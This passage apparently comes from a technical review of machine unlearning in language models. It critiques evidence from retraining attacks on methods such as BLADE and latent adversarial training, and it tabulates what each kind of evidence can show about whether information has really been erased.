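BLADE withstood reworded questions, jailbreaks, optimised prompts and attempts to detect which texts had been in the training data. But when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues retrained the model on the original forget set, much of the benefit disappeared, and the strongest competing method failed in the same way. They suggest that unlearning stops as soon as the visible traces are gone, leaving no margin of safety, and propose adding an adversary to the unlearning process.

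This result doesn't show that the facts had survived, because the forget set contains the answers and any model retrained on it would learn them. Telling the difference would require giving the same retraining to a model that never saw the forget set and comparing how fast the two improve. There is separate evidence that BLADE doesn't reproduce such a model. After unlearning 1% of TOFU with BLADE, the model gave the correct answers a probability of 0.2%, compared with 16.6% for a model trained without them.

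The same caution applies to latent adversarial training, where retraining on two forget-set examples restored much of the lost accuracy. Those examples could have taught the model a format, though hardly a whole subject. Measuring how much the format contributed would require the same retraining on a model without the knowledge.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

"Erased" can mean that no probe can read the information at some layer, that the model never outputs it, or that no method can recover it from the weights. The near-chance probe accuracy on RMU models concerns the first meaning, and the tests in this section mostly concern the other two.

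| Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Probes fail at a layer | The information is unreadable there for those probes and prompts; the model may still output it |
| The answer appears in the middle layers, well above its rank in a model that never learned it | The weights still hold the information, even if the model never outputs it |
| The model fails on direct and reworded questions | It does not output the information in the formats tried |
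| A changed prompt that does not contain the answer brings it back | The output was only suppressed, and the weights still hold the information |
| Retraining on independent facts brings the answer back, and a model that never learned it stays near chance | The weights still hold the information |
| Retraining on the forget set brings the answer back | Nothing about removal, unless a model that never learned it improves more slowly |
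| Retraining on independent facts fails to bring the answer back | This method cannot recover the information; another might |
| The edited model matches one trained without the data, including how fast it relearns | The strongest available support for removal, though still not proof |
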